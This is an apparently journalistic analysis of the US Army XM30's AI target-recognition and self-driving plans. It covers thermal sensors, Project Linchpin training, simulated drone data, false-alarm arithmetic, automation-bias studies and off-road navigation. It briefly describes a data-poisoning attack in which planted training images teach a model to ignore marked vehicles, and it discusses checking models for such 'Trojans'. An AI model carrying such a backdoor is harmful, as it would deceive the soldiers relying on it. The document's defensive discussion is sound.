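Under the Johnson criteria, an old rule of thumb from US Army night-vision research, a person looking at a screen has about an even chance of detecting an object that covers 2 pixels, recognising one that covers 8 and identifying one that covers 13. By that rule, an observer with the imaginary camera could probably identify the whole vehicle at 3 km but only detect the turret. The rule assumes decent conditions and a human observer. Haze and vibration make all three tasks harder, and a neural network may need more or fewer pixels than a person.

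The three levels happen at different distances. The imaginary camera reaches 13 pixels when the vehicle is about 3.9 km away. If the vehicle appears at 5 km and drives straight towards the camera at 10 metres a second, the crew will know for almost two minutes that something is coming without being able to say what it is. A sharper image or information from somebody closer would shorten that wait, but better detection software would not.

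In RallyPoint's *US Army takes next step to develop sensor*, Lt. Col. Scott Madore, who managed the Army's ground sensors, said a longer-range sight should let soldiers identify enemy targets while staying out of range of enemy weapons. Historical data suggest that the side that sees the other and fires first usually survives a tank battle. But even a perfect image may not show which side a vehicle is on. Russia and Ukraine both use T-72 tanks, so a crew in that war that correctly identifies a T-72 still doesn't know whose it is.

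### The thermal sensor planned for the XM30

The Army wants better images from a new thermal camera, the third-generation forward-looking infrared sensor, or 3GEN FLIR. According to *A FLIR FOR INNOVATION* (Nabors and Burkholder, 2018), users of the first generation saw glowing blobs. They could tell that something warm was moving, but often not what it was, and a still object could disappear into the background.

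The main change is that the new sensor works in two bands of infrared light. The second generation uses only long-wave infrared, while each detector in the third can sense both long-wave and mid-wave, according to Defense Daily's *Raytheon introduces third gen thermal imagers to enhance Army combat vehicle vision*. Long-wave gets through smoke and fog better because the particles in the air scatter more of the mid-wave light. Mid-wave has the longer range in clear air.

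Part of the reason is that a lens blurs every point of light slightly, and the blur grows with the wavelength. The smallest angle a lens can separate is about 1.22 times the wavelength divided by the width of the lens. For a lens 10 cm wide, that is roughly 0.05 milliradians for mid-wave light of 4 micrometres and 0.12 milliradians for long-wave light of 10 micrometres. The 2.5 m vehicle at 3 km would then have about 17 distinguishable steps from top to bottom in mid-wave, but only about seven in long-wave. A crew that switches to long-wave because of smoke might still detect the vehicle but no longer recognise it.

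The ATLAS prototype had a mid-wave camera, so it worked better in clear weather than in smoke, and its developers planned to switch to the third-generation camera. When Madore spoke to C4ISRNET for *Combining imagery tech could ease shortcomings* (2016), planners had not decided whether soldiers should switch between the two bands or see them laid over each other. The software could likewise process the bands separately or together. A network that receives both can use differences between them, but only if engineers have trained it on images that contain both.

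The new sensor can also switch between several fields of view. A camera with very fine pixels covers little ground at once. If the imaginary camera is 1,280 pixels wide, it would cover less than four degrees and need almost 100 images to look all the way round. A wide view is better for searching and a narrow one for identifying targets. Nabors and Burkholder write that the combination gives much longer detection ranges and fewer false alarms than older sensors. They give no figures for either, and Nabors worked for the Army directorate that helped to develop the sensor.

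A part called a Dewar cooler bench keeps the detector extremely cold, because at ordinary temperatures the detector's own heat would hide small differences in the scene. On 29 April 2026 the Army added $150 million to a contract with DRS Network & Imaging Systems to make these parts, with work continuing until January 2029. Army Recognition's *U.S. Army Commits $150M to 3GEN FLIR Thermal Imaging* (2026) names the XM30 and the M1E3, the next version of the Abrams tank, as the vehicles the order supports.

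The plan to use the sensor in the XM30 was less definite in 2023, when the Army gave RTX $117.5 million to start low-rate production of the sensor's core. Inside Defense reported then that the Abrams would get the sensor and the XM30 might. The Army had earlier planned to put two of the sensors in every Abrams and Bradley, about 8,300 in total, and did not develop them for the XM30. If the Army does fit them to its remaining Bradleys, any advantage the XM30 has over them in finding targets will have to come from its software and its other cameras.

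An Army official told Janes in July 2023 that no other sensor produced images this good for developing the service's machine learning. *Supporting maneuver through acquisition* (Nesaw, 2024) also describes AI processing of the images as a future capability. A network trained on images from an older camera won't necessarily perform better with a sharper one, because heat patterns, noise and sharpness all differ between the two sets of images. The Army therefore needs new training images as well as new cameras.

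### Training and updating the models

Project Linchpin is the Army's attempt to train AI models for many weapons and sensors at once. Its lead, Bharat Patel, had argued that the Army couldn't afford to have each programme office build its own training system, and the Army announced the project in October 2022. According to DefenseScoop's *Project Linchpin aims to set Army on sustainable path toward integrating AI* (2023), the project started with TITAN, a ground station that collects data from satellites, aircraft and ground sensors.

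Patel expected to reuse models, such as a radar model for TITAN that the Army could adapt for an aircraft without hiring a company to build another. The XM30 is likely to benefit less, because a tank seen from above looks very different from one seen from a vehicle a few kilometres away, when grass hides the tracks and a ridge may hide the hull.

*Project Linchpin* (Patel and Anderson, 2024) describes the process, which begins with collecting images. At first, the project had to send teams to each programme office to fetch them. Somebody then had to pick out the useful parts by hand, because hours of video may contain only a few moments worth training on.

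Next, people or software label what each image contains. By April 2024 Linchpin and its partners had more than a million labels. But video at 30 images a second with five vehicles in view produces 150 labels every second, so less than two hours of it would yield a million, nearly all of them almost identical. The variety of places, seasons, angles and vehicles matters far more than the total, and the slides don't include a breakdown.

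After training, the Army measures the model's performance and checks it for "Trojans", hidden faults that an attacker has planted. An attacker could add training images that teach the model to ignore any vehicle with a certain mark on it. A reliable test also needs images from places and days that are not in the training data. If engineers split one video between training and testing, the model can score well because the test images are nearly the same as those it trained on.

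The Army then sends the model to the sensor or vehicle, ideally without changing any other software, which the XM30's open architecture would make easier. It also collects new data to improve the next version. Patel said that machine learning is "almost never done", because a model's performance can fall when new data differs from its training images. Engineers call this model drift. A network trained in the Californian desert may do badly in a snowy forest, where the background and the contrast between a warm engine and the ground are different.

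Enemies can also cause drift on purpose. In Ukraine, Russian crews have covered tanks with sheet-metal shells to protect them from drones, which makes them look more like sheds than tanks. In European Security & Defence's *The Pentagon's new Project Linchpin* (2025), Bradley Boyd of the Hoover Institution expects an enemy to change its targets' appearance, which would quickly make the Army's training data obsolete. He also thinks the Army's networks cannot deliver updates over the air to systems in the field, so vehicles would have to keep using outdated models for a while. Boyd said he had no direct experience of Linchpin, but his point about networks applies to any programme that relies on frequent updates. An armoured brigade may have poor connections in combat, when it most needs a new model.

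Retraining a network to find a new drone may also make it worse at finding an old truck, so engineers need to repeat the earlier tests before they send out the updated version. They have less time for those tests when the Army wants to respond quickly to a new threat.

In the same article, Alan Shark, who teaches public policy at George Mason University, doubts that the Army has the data or the people for this work. He says that its sensor data have historically been scattered, unlabelled or "dirty", and that it depends heavily on contractors for the skills. Patel's team told Defense One (2023) that the Army had planned from the start to divide the work among several companies, with separate contracts for labelling, testing and training. The Army was still looking for better ways to prepare data in September 2025, when it named six winners of a competition to check and enrich training data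 automatically. Hepburn (2025) describes Linchpin as one of the competition's partners in *Army selects six winners in xTech AI Grand Challenge competition*.

Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, told European Security & Defence that testing each model separately does not rule out failures that come from combining them. In the engagement described above, for example, the detector's box might wobble by five pixels between images. That hardly matters for labelling a truck, but at 3 km it amounts to 75 cm, and at ten images a second the tracker could register the wobble as a speed of 7.5 metres a second. Unless the tracker smooths it out, fire control will aim ahead of a stationary truck.

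### Simulated drones for the XM30

Linchpin's clearest connection to the XM30 is a contract for software to detect and recognise drones near the vehicle. *Pioneering a Digital-First Approach, U.S. Army Contracts Digital Twin Simulation Company*, a Duality AI press release of 10 April 2025, announced the award from the XM30 programme office. Linchpin and the Army Research Laboratory were to train the software's AI model on images from Duality's simulator, Falcon. The simulator uses virtual cameras to photograph "digital twins", which are detailed computer models of real objects and places.

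Drones are an obvious case for this method. They are small, fast and easy to confuse with birds, and the imaginary camera would capture only six pixels of a 30 cm drone at 1 km. Good photographs of the right models in military settings are also hard to find. A simulator can produce as many images as the engineers want, in any weather, and label them automatically because it already has the position of every drone in the scene. The XM30 team could also use it to test different cameras and mounting positions before building a prototype.

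Under the plan in the release, the laboratory would first deliver a model that worked while connected to the simulator. It would then improve the model and the simulation together, and later consider using simulated images for other targets. The first milestone would show that the software could find simulated drones, which is a sensible place to start but weak evidence that it could find real ones.

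Simulated images differ from real ones in ways that people may not notice but a network may learn to rely on. The edges may be too clean, the sky too smooth or the trees too similar. Many simulated drone datasets use simplified objects and generic city scenes, and networks trained on them often do much worse on real images. Infrared is harder to simulate because the simulator must assign a believable temperature to every surface, including the drone's motors and battery, a sunlit wall and a road cooling after dark. Engineers usually reduce the gap by mixing some real images into the training data or finishing the training on real images.

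Duality says in its release that simulated data can match or improve on results from real data. Mejia, Shah and colleagues (2025) provide some support for this in *Fine-Tuning Yolov8 for Accurate Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Detection with Digital Twin Simulation*, which describes Duality's work with the Army office responsible for ground combat vehicles. They trained versions of YOLOv8, a widely used detection network, on real images, on simulated images and on a mixture. The version trained only on simulated images beat the one trained only on real images, and the version trained on the mixture did best.

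The result is plausible, but it comes from work by the company that sells the simulator. It also depends on the quality of the real images. Simulated images can easily outperform a small or poorly matched set of real photographs, and the simulator was used because good photographs were scarce. The success of mixing real and simulated images is more useful to the Army, because it suggests that simulation reduces the need for real images but does not remove it.

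*SimD3* (2026) introduced a less idealized set of simulated images, in which some drones carry payloads that change their outline and birds fly through the scenes as distractions. The paper tested its networks on several collections of real images that were not used in training. A modified version of an older YOLO network did consistently better than the standard one. The XM30's software should also be tested on unfamiliar real images, preferably from the vehicle's own cameras while it is moving.

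As of October 2026, the Congressional Research Service considered it unclear whether the XM30 would have its own defence against drones. The Army is developing fire-control software that could form part of such a defence. The software aims a remotely operated weapon at small drones while the vehicle carrying the weapon is moving. The Army's Armaments Center tested it in April 2026. Barth (2026), in *Army Armaments Center develops new counter-UAS capability*, reports that the system destroyed drones, but not how many it missed. The developers had adapted the software from a cancelled scout helicopter programme, and they planned to test it next with faster vehicles and faster drones.

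## How accurate is it, and do crews do better with it?

Three numbers describe how well target-recognition software works. The detection rate is the share of real targets the software reports. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless objects it reports as targets. Precision is the share of its alerts that are right. Crews notice precision most, because they have to deal with every alert but never see the objects the software correctly ignored.

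Suppose an XM30's cameras pass over 1,000 objects in a morning, 10 of them enemy vehicles and the rest mostly rocks, sheds, parked cars and sun-warmed bushes. If the software detects 90 per cent of targets and wrongly flags 2 per cent of other objects, the crew will get alerts for 9 enemy vehicles and about 20 other objects. Its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is therefore about 31 per cent.

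| Invented software | Right alerts | Wrong alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% detection, 2% false alarms | 9 | 20 | 31% |
| 100% detection, 2% false alarms | 10 | 20 | 34% |
| 90% detection, 0.2% false alarms | 9 | 2 | 82% |

Detecting every target would barely raise precision, the share of alerts that are right, but cutting false alarms to a tenth would raise it greatly, because harmless objects outnumber targets by 99 to one. Precision falls as targets get rarer. If only one of the 1,000 objects were an enemy vehicle, about one alert in 23 would be right. Crews also spend much of their time with no enemy in view, when any alert would be false.

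A single figure for "accuracy" can therefore mislead. The National Interest's *The U.S. Army's Powerful Target Detection System Will Change Warfare* gives the accuracy of the Army's software as up to 98 per cent. If that is the share of all objects classified correctly, the first program in the table would also score roughly 98 per cent, although more than two-thirds of its alerts are wrong, and a program that never reported anything would score 99 per cent. The figure may instead be the share of enemy vehicles that the software labelled correctly, which would be more impressive but would still leave out false alarms.

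Video increases the risk of false alarms because the software examines the same rock many times a second. If it had a one-in-a-thousand chance of mistaking the rock for a tank in each image, and examined ten images a second, it would have a 45 per cent chance of at least one false alarm within a minute. This calculation treats each image as a fresh chance, which is a simplification. Designers can make the software wait for several detections in a row before it alerts the crew, but this causes a short delay. For a crew, false alarms per hour would be the most useful figure.

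### Trials with soldiers

BAE Systems, which makes the Bradley, planned the most recent publicised trials on ground vehicles. According to Breaking Defense's *BAE to debut AI-powered target recognition on Bradley, AMPVs* (2025), in January 2026 the company would put its target-recognition software on Bradleys at a III Corps event at Fort Hood, Texas, and on Armored Multi-Purpose Vehicles, which are turretless carriers, at another Army exercise. BAE had trained the software on images from a military simulator. Don Widener, a technology chief at the company, said that soldiers with this kind of help "always" do better than soldiers without it.

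That is a vendor's claim, and Widener gave no figures for soldiers, targets or false alarms to support it. The Army had no contract for the software at the time. Neither BAE nor the Army appears to have published any results from the two exercises held since.

Widener also said that the Army's training images were mostly taken from above, so the models needed retraining for the view from the ground. This is hard to reconcile with the years of research on ground vehicles that Mathew Wilson of the C5ISR Center described to Lafontaine. Widener was selling a ground-level model, which is a reason for caution about his account, but he may be right that the Army lacks enough variety in its ground-level images.

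At Fort Carson in November 2025, the 4th Infantry Division added target recognition to the second of its Ivy Sting experiments, a series testing a new command network. In the U.S. Army's *Next Generation Command and Control* (2025), a transcript of a call with reporters, Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis said his team had spent a week training the models on "hulks", the old vehicles that soldiers shoot at on the range. When the software labelled a hulk as a tank, the label started a request for artillery fire.

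Ellis told reporters that target recognition should make the division faster, but he couldn't say by how much. Breaking Defense's *‘That’s a tank’* (2025) reported that the system was good at identifying one target, and that the next step was to tell several apart. Ellis also said that the division had to put a lot of effort into training the models properly.

This is weak evidence for the XM30. The camera was on a drone, which a vendor's account in COTS Journal's *Inside Track* identifies as a Ghost-X that sent live video to software from the company Striveworks. A hulk on an open range is much easier to see from above than a camouflaged vehicle is from another vehicle. It also doesn't move, hide or have a warm engine. The team had trained the models on the range's own hulks, so the exercise mainly tested whether the software could find them again.

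Small demonstrations also measure detection rates poorly. Software that finds only 74 per cent of targets has about a one-in-twenty chance of finding all ten in a test of ten, so a perfect score on a handful of hulks would not rule out a miss rate of about a quarter.

In May 2026 the experiments grew into a division-sized exercise, which the U.S. Army's *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale* describes. The Army does not appear to have released target-recognition figures from that exercise either.

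Project Convergence, the Army's series of large technology experiments, drew similar praise. At an event at Fort Irwin, California, in 2025, drones took off, searched an area and reported possible targets without further help from soldiers. Sgt. Brian Ward, a squad leader, called this "a game changer" and hoped that the system could detect more targets. Lafontaine reported Ward's opinion and Wilson's, but no detection rate or false alarm rate. Ward's opinion has some value because he would have to use the equipment. But a soldier who sees the software find targets on a screen has no way of noticing the ones that both of them missed.

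Sampson's *US Army tests fire control software that helps moving vehicles kill drones* (2026) describes the Army's 2026 test of fire control against drones. The test covered aiming, so it doesn't show whether software can pick out a target.

### Why accuracy falls in new conditions

Army researchers warned in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information* (2024) that current target classifiers "perform poorly in open-set conditions", where they can encounter things that were not in their training images. A network trained to recognize six types of vehicle has to give a seventh type one of the six labels or ignore it. It could label a combine harvester as a tank, or treat a new enemy vehicle as part of the background.

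Even when the objects are familiar, rain and fog reduce the contrast in a thermal image. Around dawn and dusk, a parked vehicle and the ground behind it can have nearly the same temperature, so the vehicle's outline fades. An armoured unit's own vehicles also throw up dust whenever they move or fire, which is when the crew most needs to see.

Partial cover hides the features that a network uses to recognize a target. A branch across the middle of a tank may split it into two warm shapes, neither of which looks like a tank. Because a network learns what targets look like, it may also give a high score to a decoy, such as a cheap frame with the right outline and a heater inside.

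Civilians can reduce precision even if the network works as well as before. Suppose the invented vehicle drives into a town, where its cameras scan 5,000 objects instead of 1,000, with the same 10 enemy vehicles among them. At a false alarm rate of 2 per cent, the crew gets about 100 wrong alerts and 9 right ones, and precision falls from 31 per cent to 8. A network trained on few images of towns will probably do worse.

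If the new conditions also cut detection to 60 per cent and raised false alarms to 5 per cent, the crew would get 6 right alerts and about 50 wrong ones even among the original 1,000 objects. Those two percentages are invented. No measurement of how much performance drops in new conditions appears to be public for any software the Army has tried on a ground vehicle. Such a measurement would be more informative than a score from a familiar test range. It would also help the crew, who can see that the weather is bad but not how it has affected the detection rate.

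### Faster searches and better detection

In laboratory experiments, target recognition often helps people find targets. In Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson's *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System* (2017), 28 soldiers looked for simulated human targets in a virtual environment with and without an aid. They detected more targets with the aid, especially at night, and were better at telling friend from enemy when it had marked the figure. An older Army study at Fort Knox, Jobe and Witmer's *Effects of Target Acquisition and Prioritization Information on Gunner Simulator Performance*, found that information about where targets were and which mattered most would be very valuable to a vehicle's gunner.

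Cueing saves time mainly in searching for a target, and much less in checking it. *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) uses a simple model in which a person inspects objects one by one and, on average, finds the target after inspecting half of them. The search time is a + nT/2, where n is the number of objects, T is the time to reject one of them, and a is the time to confirm the target and respond. A perfect cue sends the person straight to the target, which cuts the time to a + T.

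In an earlier experiment at the same laboratory, such a cue cut the average search time from 10 seconds to 5. The researchers estimated that confirming and responding took 4.6 of those 5 seconds, and that no cue could remove that time. An XM30 gunner would also have to spend time checking false alarms. At 5 seconds each, the 20 in the worked example would take 100 seconds.

Some soldiers get no measurable benefit from aided target recognition. *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022) tested 40 soldiers at a virtual guard post, where simulated soldiers approached one at a time among civilians. Participants had to decide from the uniform's pattern whether to shoot, while also watching nearby windows. The display put a yellow box around the approaching soldier, added a soft yellow glow, or added nothing. The boxes and glows also appeared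 on about a third of the civilians, to imitate false alarms.

Neither kind of marking notably changed how many wrong decisions participants made or how well they watched the windows. With boxes, they let the approaching soldier come slightly closer before deciding, to an average of 25 metres, compared with 27.7 metres without an aid. Across all the conditions, they misjudged friendly soldiers 31 per cent of the time and enemies 15 per cent. The markings probably made little difference because the soldier was easy to find but the uniform was hard to identify. Marking helps only with finding a target, so a box around a vehicle will not give much help to a crew that has trouble telling whose it is.

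An aid could still help the XM30's crew by freeing time for other jobs. Chen and Terrence (2008), in *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*, describe an earlier Army simulator experiment in which people worked as gunners while controlling a robot and answering messages. When they received cues that always gave the correct direction of targets, they did better at all three tasks and rated their workload lower. However, the Army doesn't expect to have software that accurate.

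### Targets without a mark

But in the same experiment, participants with the aid noticed significantly fewer of the neutral targets in the simulated scene, which the aid never marked, than participants without it. They looked around less because they relied on the cues to know when to look.

Warden and colleagues describe a similar result from an experiment in which soldiers saw cues that were right 85 per cent of the time, some on a helmet display and others on a handheld screen. The helmet display helped more when the cue was right and did more harm when it was wrong. It also made soldiers less likely to notice dangerous targets that had no cue.

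This matters more in a crew of two, where nobody is free to look elsewhere. If the gunner stares at marked targets while the driver is busy, the crew may not notice an unmarked missile team. A test that counts only the marked targets a crew hits would not detect this problem.

### Too many false alarms

False alarms can also make people worse at finding real targets. In *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018) had 140 people click on every tank in computer-generated grassland scenes. The Army partly funded the work, but the participants were students and online workers. One group had an aid that left some tanks unmarked. The other group's aid marked every tank but also put a tank symbol over some houses. The share of correct marking varied from 25 to 100 per cent.

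People whose aid marked houses were more than four times as likely to miss a tank, even though every tank had a symbol over it. They were also about twice as likely to click on something that was not a tank. Even a fairly small share of false alarms made them miss more tanks than they did with no aid. The other group searched for longer, so they never did worse than without help, however many tanks the aid left unmarked. People in the false-alarm group spent less time on each scene as the aid got worse, which suggests they were giving up.

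At the experiment's 85 per cent level, 30 of the 36 symbols were over tanks and 6 were over houses. That is a precision of 83 per cent, close to the best row of the worked example's table. The 31 per cent in the table's first row falls between the experiment's two worst levels.

False alarms did the most harm with distant tanks, which people found hard to check for themselves. Monfort and colleagues suggest that if software is unreliable at long range, designers might let it mark only near targets and leave the far ones to people. For the XM30, this would remove much of the software's value, since the Army wants the vehicle to detect enemies from farther away than they can detect it.

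Participants trusted both kinds of aid about equally, so they seem not to have noticed how much the false alarms were hurting their performance. Monfort and colleagues therefore recommend limits or training if soldiers can change the software's sensitivity. A nervous crew will want to turn the sensitivity up, because a missed tank is more frightening than a false alarm, but doing so could make them miss more tanks.

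Soldiers in combat would presumably try harder than the participants in the experiment, who earned three dollars or course credit. But crews have to keep watch for hours, and the tanks in the experiment stood in the open in clear daylight, which made them easier to check than most real targets.

Chen and Terrence tested aids that were prone either to false alarms or to misses. False alarms did more harm to participants who rated themselves good at controlling their attention, while misses did more harm to the rest. Chen and Terrence also cite a review which found that aids less than about 70 per cent reliable were worse than no aid. Most of that research came from people monitoring displays for drones. The kind of error and the distance also matter, and Monfort and colleagues' results suggest that no single threshold fits every task.

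### Accepting wrong alerts

People may also act on an alert without checking it properly, which researchers call automation bias. Warden and colleagues measured it by having 56 students wear a headset and search a room for an object among 48 similar ones. For half of the students, on 17 per cent of trials, a cue indicated the wrong object, which closely resembled the right one. They knew the cue might be wrong, and could answer that the object was not there.

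These students chose correctly 89 per cent of the time when an arrow pointed to the right object, but only 13 per cent of the time when it pointed to the wrong one. When the cue was instead a picture of an object that they had to find themselves, accuracy fell much less, from 80 per cent with a correct cue to 43 per cent with an incorrect one.

The unreliable arrow still helped on average: about 76 per cent of answers were correct with it, compared with 65 per cent with no cue. This average can hide a serious problem in combat, because the extra errors come when the software has picked out something that only looks like a target. The ATLAS prototype, which swung the gun towards whatever the operator touched on the screen, worked more like the arrow than the picture.

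Military training may reduce the problem. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same task in 2022. Participants decided from pictures whether aircraft were friendly or hostile, then received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

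In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues estimated that, when the advice was wrong, cadets would follow it in 8.3 per cent of trials and the public in 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

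The cadets' larger problem was rejecting correct advice, which they did in 44.4 per cent of trials, about the same rate as the public. Some may have been confident in their first answer rather than distrustful of the AI, but the experiment could not separate the two. Either would lead an XM30 crew to dismiss a correct alert. The cadets were also looking at still pictures in a survey rather than operating a vehicle under fire, so their low rate of automation bias may not carry over to a crew in combat.

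There is another reason to expect less automation bias among trained crews than among students. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that most of the studies showing the bias used people with no stake in the task or tested experts on work unlike their own. When experts did work that resembled their real jobs, evidence of the bias was much weaker or absent. Warden and colleagues' 13 per cent is therefore a poor prediction for an experienced gunner. But crews will usually have to decide faster than a doctor reading a scan, and better software may make the bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate, since people had less reason to keep checking.

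*To Shoot or Not to Shoot?* (Camacho, Bolton and colleagues, 2023) describes a small experiment based on the XM30's two-person crew. Fourteen people, only four of them active-duty soldiers, took firing instructions from a person, a small robot and a computer voice, knowing that the instructions might be wrong. They did slightly worse with the computer voice, and the soldiers preferred the human. Some soldiers said aloud that they should not shoot and then shot anyway. With so few participants, and simulated targets on slides, the experiment can't establish how common that would be, but it does show that people can recognise a wrong target and still fire.

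### What reduces these errors?

The best-supported remedy comes from cancer screening. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* compared ways of showing people the software's marks on medical images. People missed fewer cancers with a "confirm" mode, whose name suggests that the software serves as a check on their own judgement, than with marks that appeared automatically. They missed 21 per cent in confirm mode and 32 per cent in an interactive mode, and confirm mode did not add false alarms. An XM30 crew could work this way when it has time, for example by scanning a ridge before turning on the marks, but in an ambush it would lose the speed that makes the software attractive.

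Telling people how often the software is wrong has also helped, up to a point. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, people searched for underwater mines with an aid whose false alarm rate changed partway through. Those who had been told about the change trusted the aid more and stayed about as ready to report a mine as before, while the readiness of those who hadn't been told shifted with the aid. But the information did not make up for a poor aid. At the high false alarm rate, people were worse at telling mines from other objects than they were with no aid.

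The West Point cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of trials) than when it was described as still being tested (4.6 per cent). That is sensible if the description is true, but exaggerating how thoroughly the software has been tested could lead a crew to accept more of its mistakes.

Changing how the marks look has had mixed results. Warden and colleagues' picture cue made people check more carefully, but they took longer than with no cue. The soft glow in the guard-post experiment was meant to distract soldiers less than a box, but it did not clearly improve their performance, and they liked it less.

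### Was Norman right in 2022?

Norman called the Army's first aims for AI feasible and told the 2022 conference that solutions were already available. According to Demarest, Norman also said that soldiers' feedback and hands-on experiments had guided the near-term plans.

He was right if he meant that software could find vehicles in a thermal image and show them to a crew, because ATLAS had done that two years before his speech. The public record does not support the stronger claim that software could already do enough of the searching for two people to fight as well as three. Three years after the speech, a division with help from several AI companies was still working on getting software to tell more than one kind of target apart, using a drone's view of wrecks on the division's own range.

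The experiments also suggest that a good detection rate is not enough to achieve the stronger version. The software must raise very few false alarms, particularly at long range, and the crew must keep looking for what it misses. Norman gave no figures for either.

The Army may have better results that it keeps secret for good reason. An enemy who knew the software's detection rate in fog, or which vehicles it confuses, could plan around it. But secrecy doesn't explain every gap, because the Army could publish how much faster crews were with the aid, or whether they noticed fewer unmarked targets, without revealing a range or a weakness. It has released gunnery scores and soldiers' ratings of their trust from earlier experiments.

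The Army has published no detection rate, false alarm rate or precision for the XM30's AI software, and no comparison of the same crew's performance with the software on and off. It now has vehicles for that comparison. *Test Plans Change, Small Distinctions Emerge Between XM30 Bradley Replacement Prototypes* (Tegler, 2026) reported in October that prototypes had reached Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland and Fort Hood. A useful trial would use terrain that was not in the software's training data, include civilians, decoys and targets that the software fails to mark, and count what crews miss as well as what they hit.

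## How would the vehicle steer itself across country?

The Army has said even less about how the XM30 would steer itself than about how it would find targets. Heaton's list of planned features included waypoint navigation, but he did not describe the sensors or software. Most off-road test vehicles use similar methods to drive themselves, so they are a reasonable guide to what the XM30 would need.

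### From a point on a map to a moving vehicle

The crew first chooses waypoints on a digital map. Soldiers did this for the robots at Fort Carson in 2020, according to Breaking Defense's *Robots & Puddles* (2020). Software can also choose the waypoints. *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (2026) describes a planner that turns a distant goal into a series of waypoints for Phoenix, the Army Research Laboratory's driving software.

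The vehicle then estimates its own position. A satellite receiver gives a location, and an inertial unit measures acceleration and turning so the computer can update the position between satellite readings. In *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (2026), a full-size light off-road vehicle used both and reported its position to about 4 cm. This required correction signals from the internet, which an armoured unit in combat couldn't count on getting.

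Next, sensors measure the ground ahead. The most useful is usually lidar, which times the reflections of laser pulses to build a three-dimensional picture. Cameras add colour and texture, which help tell a bush from a rock. The best-known off-road test vehicles belong to RACER, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. They carry several lidars and pairs of cameras, as well as infrared cameras and radar, according to Army Technology's *DARPA's uncrewed combat RACER completes first off road test*.

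Software divides the ground into a grid and scores each cell by how hard it is to cross. Firm, flat ground scores low, steep or soft ground scores high, and a tree trunk is off limits. Neural networks now do much of this work, and they help most at a distance, where lidar data is sparse. *RoadRunner* (2024) compared one such network with an existing system, X-Racer. The network's average squared error was about half that of X-Racer. X-Racer already found every hazard close to the vehicle, but the network was better beyond 25 metres.

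A planner then looks for the route with the lowest total cost. Suppose the direct route to the next point crosses 4 cells of boggy ground at a cost of 5 each, for a total of 20, and a detour on a dry track crosses 8 cells at a cost of 1 each, for a total of 8. The planner takes the detour, although it is twice as long. But if the software mistakenly gives each boggy cell a cost of 1.5, the direct route totals 6, and the vehicle drives into the mud. A better planner would not prevent this, because the error is in the cost assigned to the bog, not in the choice of route.

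*Off-Road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability* (2025) describes a real-world test on a course about 9 metres long. One planner reached the goal by detouring onto a paved road to the right. Two others drove into twigs that were hard to distinguish from dry grass and got stuck.

Most systems plan at two scales. A long-range planner picks the general route, and a short-range one keeps revising the steering as new obstacles come into view. The short-range planner commonly generates thousands of slightly different sequences of steering and speed, and predicts where each would take the vehicle over the next few seconds. It adds up the penalties for each sequence, then blends the sequences, giving the most weight to those with the lowest totals. The vehicle carries out only the first moment of the blended sequence before the planner starts again. The experiment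 with the twigs used this method with 4,096 sequences, each predicted five seconds ahead.

Finally, electronic controls move the throttle, brakes and steering. A tracked vehicle turns by running one track faster than the other, so its tracks slip sideways in every turn, which makes its path harder to predict than a car's. A person can take over at any point, either because the software prompts them to or because the driver dislikes what it is doing.

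### Why open country is harder than a road

Unlike open country, a road has lanes, a fairly even surface and mapped edges. The Army began testing commercial self-driving cars and vans at Fort Benning, Georgia, in November 2026. Nieberg (2026) reports in *The Army is testing self-driving vehicles at bases in Georgia and Texas* that human drivers will spend the first few weeks driving around the base to collect mapping data. An XM30 crew can't collect data this way on ground the enemy holds.

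Tall grass, for example, reflects many of the laser pulses, so the lidar detects a surface where there is none. If the software treats that surface as solid, the vehicle can't cross a meadow, but if it treats all grass as soft, the vehicle may drive into a hidden ditch. A camera can help the software recognise grass but can't show what is under it.

Even a ditch in bare ground is hard to judge from far away, because the sensor sees only the top of the far wall over the near edge. The visible depth is the sensor's height above the ground times the ditch's width, divided by the distance. The table shows what the sensor can see at the last moment when the vehicle could still stop. It assumes that the sensor is 2.5 m above the ground, the ditch is 2 m wide, and the vehicle takes one second to react and then brakes at 3 m/s².

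| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Visible depth of the ditch at that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 18 km/h | 9 m | 55 cm |
| 36 km/h | 27 m | 19 cm |
| 48 km/h | 43 m | 12 cm |

At 48 km/h, a shallow dip and a deep anti-tank ditch look the same until it is too late to stop, so the software must either slow down for both or risk driving into a ditch. Water makes this worse because it hides the bottom at any distance. Jeffery Langhout, who directed the Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center, told reporters in 2020 that the Army had no sensor that could distinguish a small puddle from one eight feet deep.

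Slowing down for every dip can also mean slowing down for ditches that aren't there. *Model Predictive Control for Aggressive Driving Over Uneven Terrain* (2023) treats false ditch detections as a separate performance measure because they are so common. Hilltops cause similar trouble. RoadRunner's cameras had plenty of information when the vehicle was driving downhill, but near a summit they might see none of the ground beyond. A human driver in that position usually assumes that the ground continues.

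How muddy the ground is depends on recent rain and how many vehicles have already churned it up. A camera can show that the ground is wet but not how much weight it will bear. Software trained on a two-ton buggy could therefore rate a bog as easy to cross, which is true for the buggy but badly wrong for a much heavier infantry fighting vehicle.

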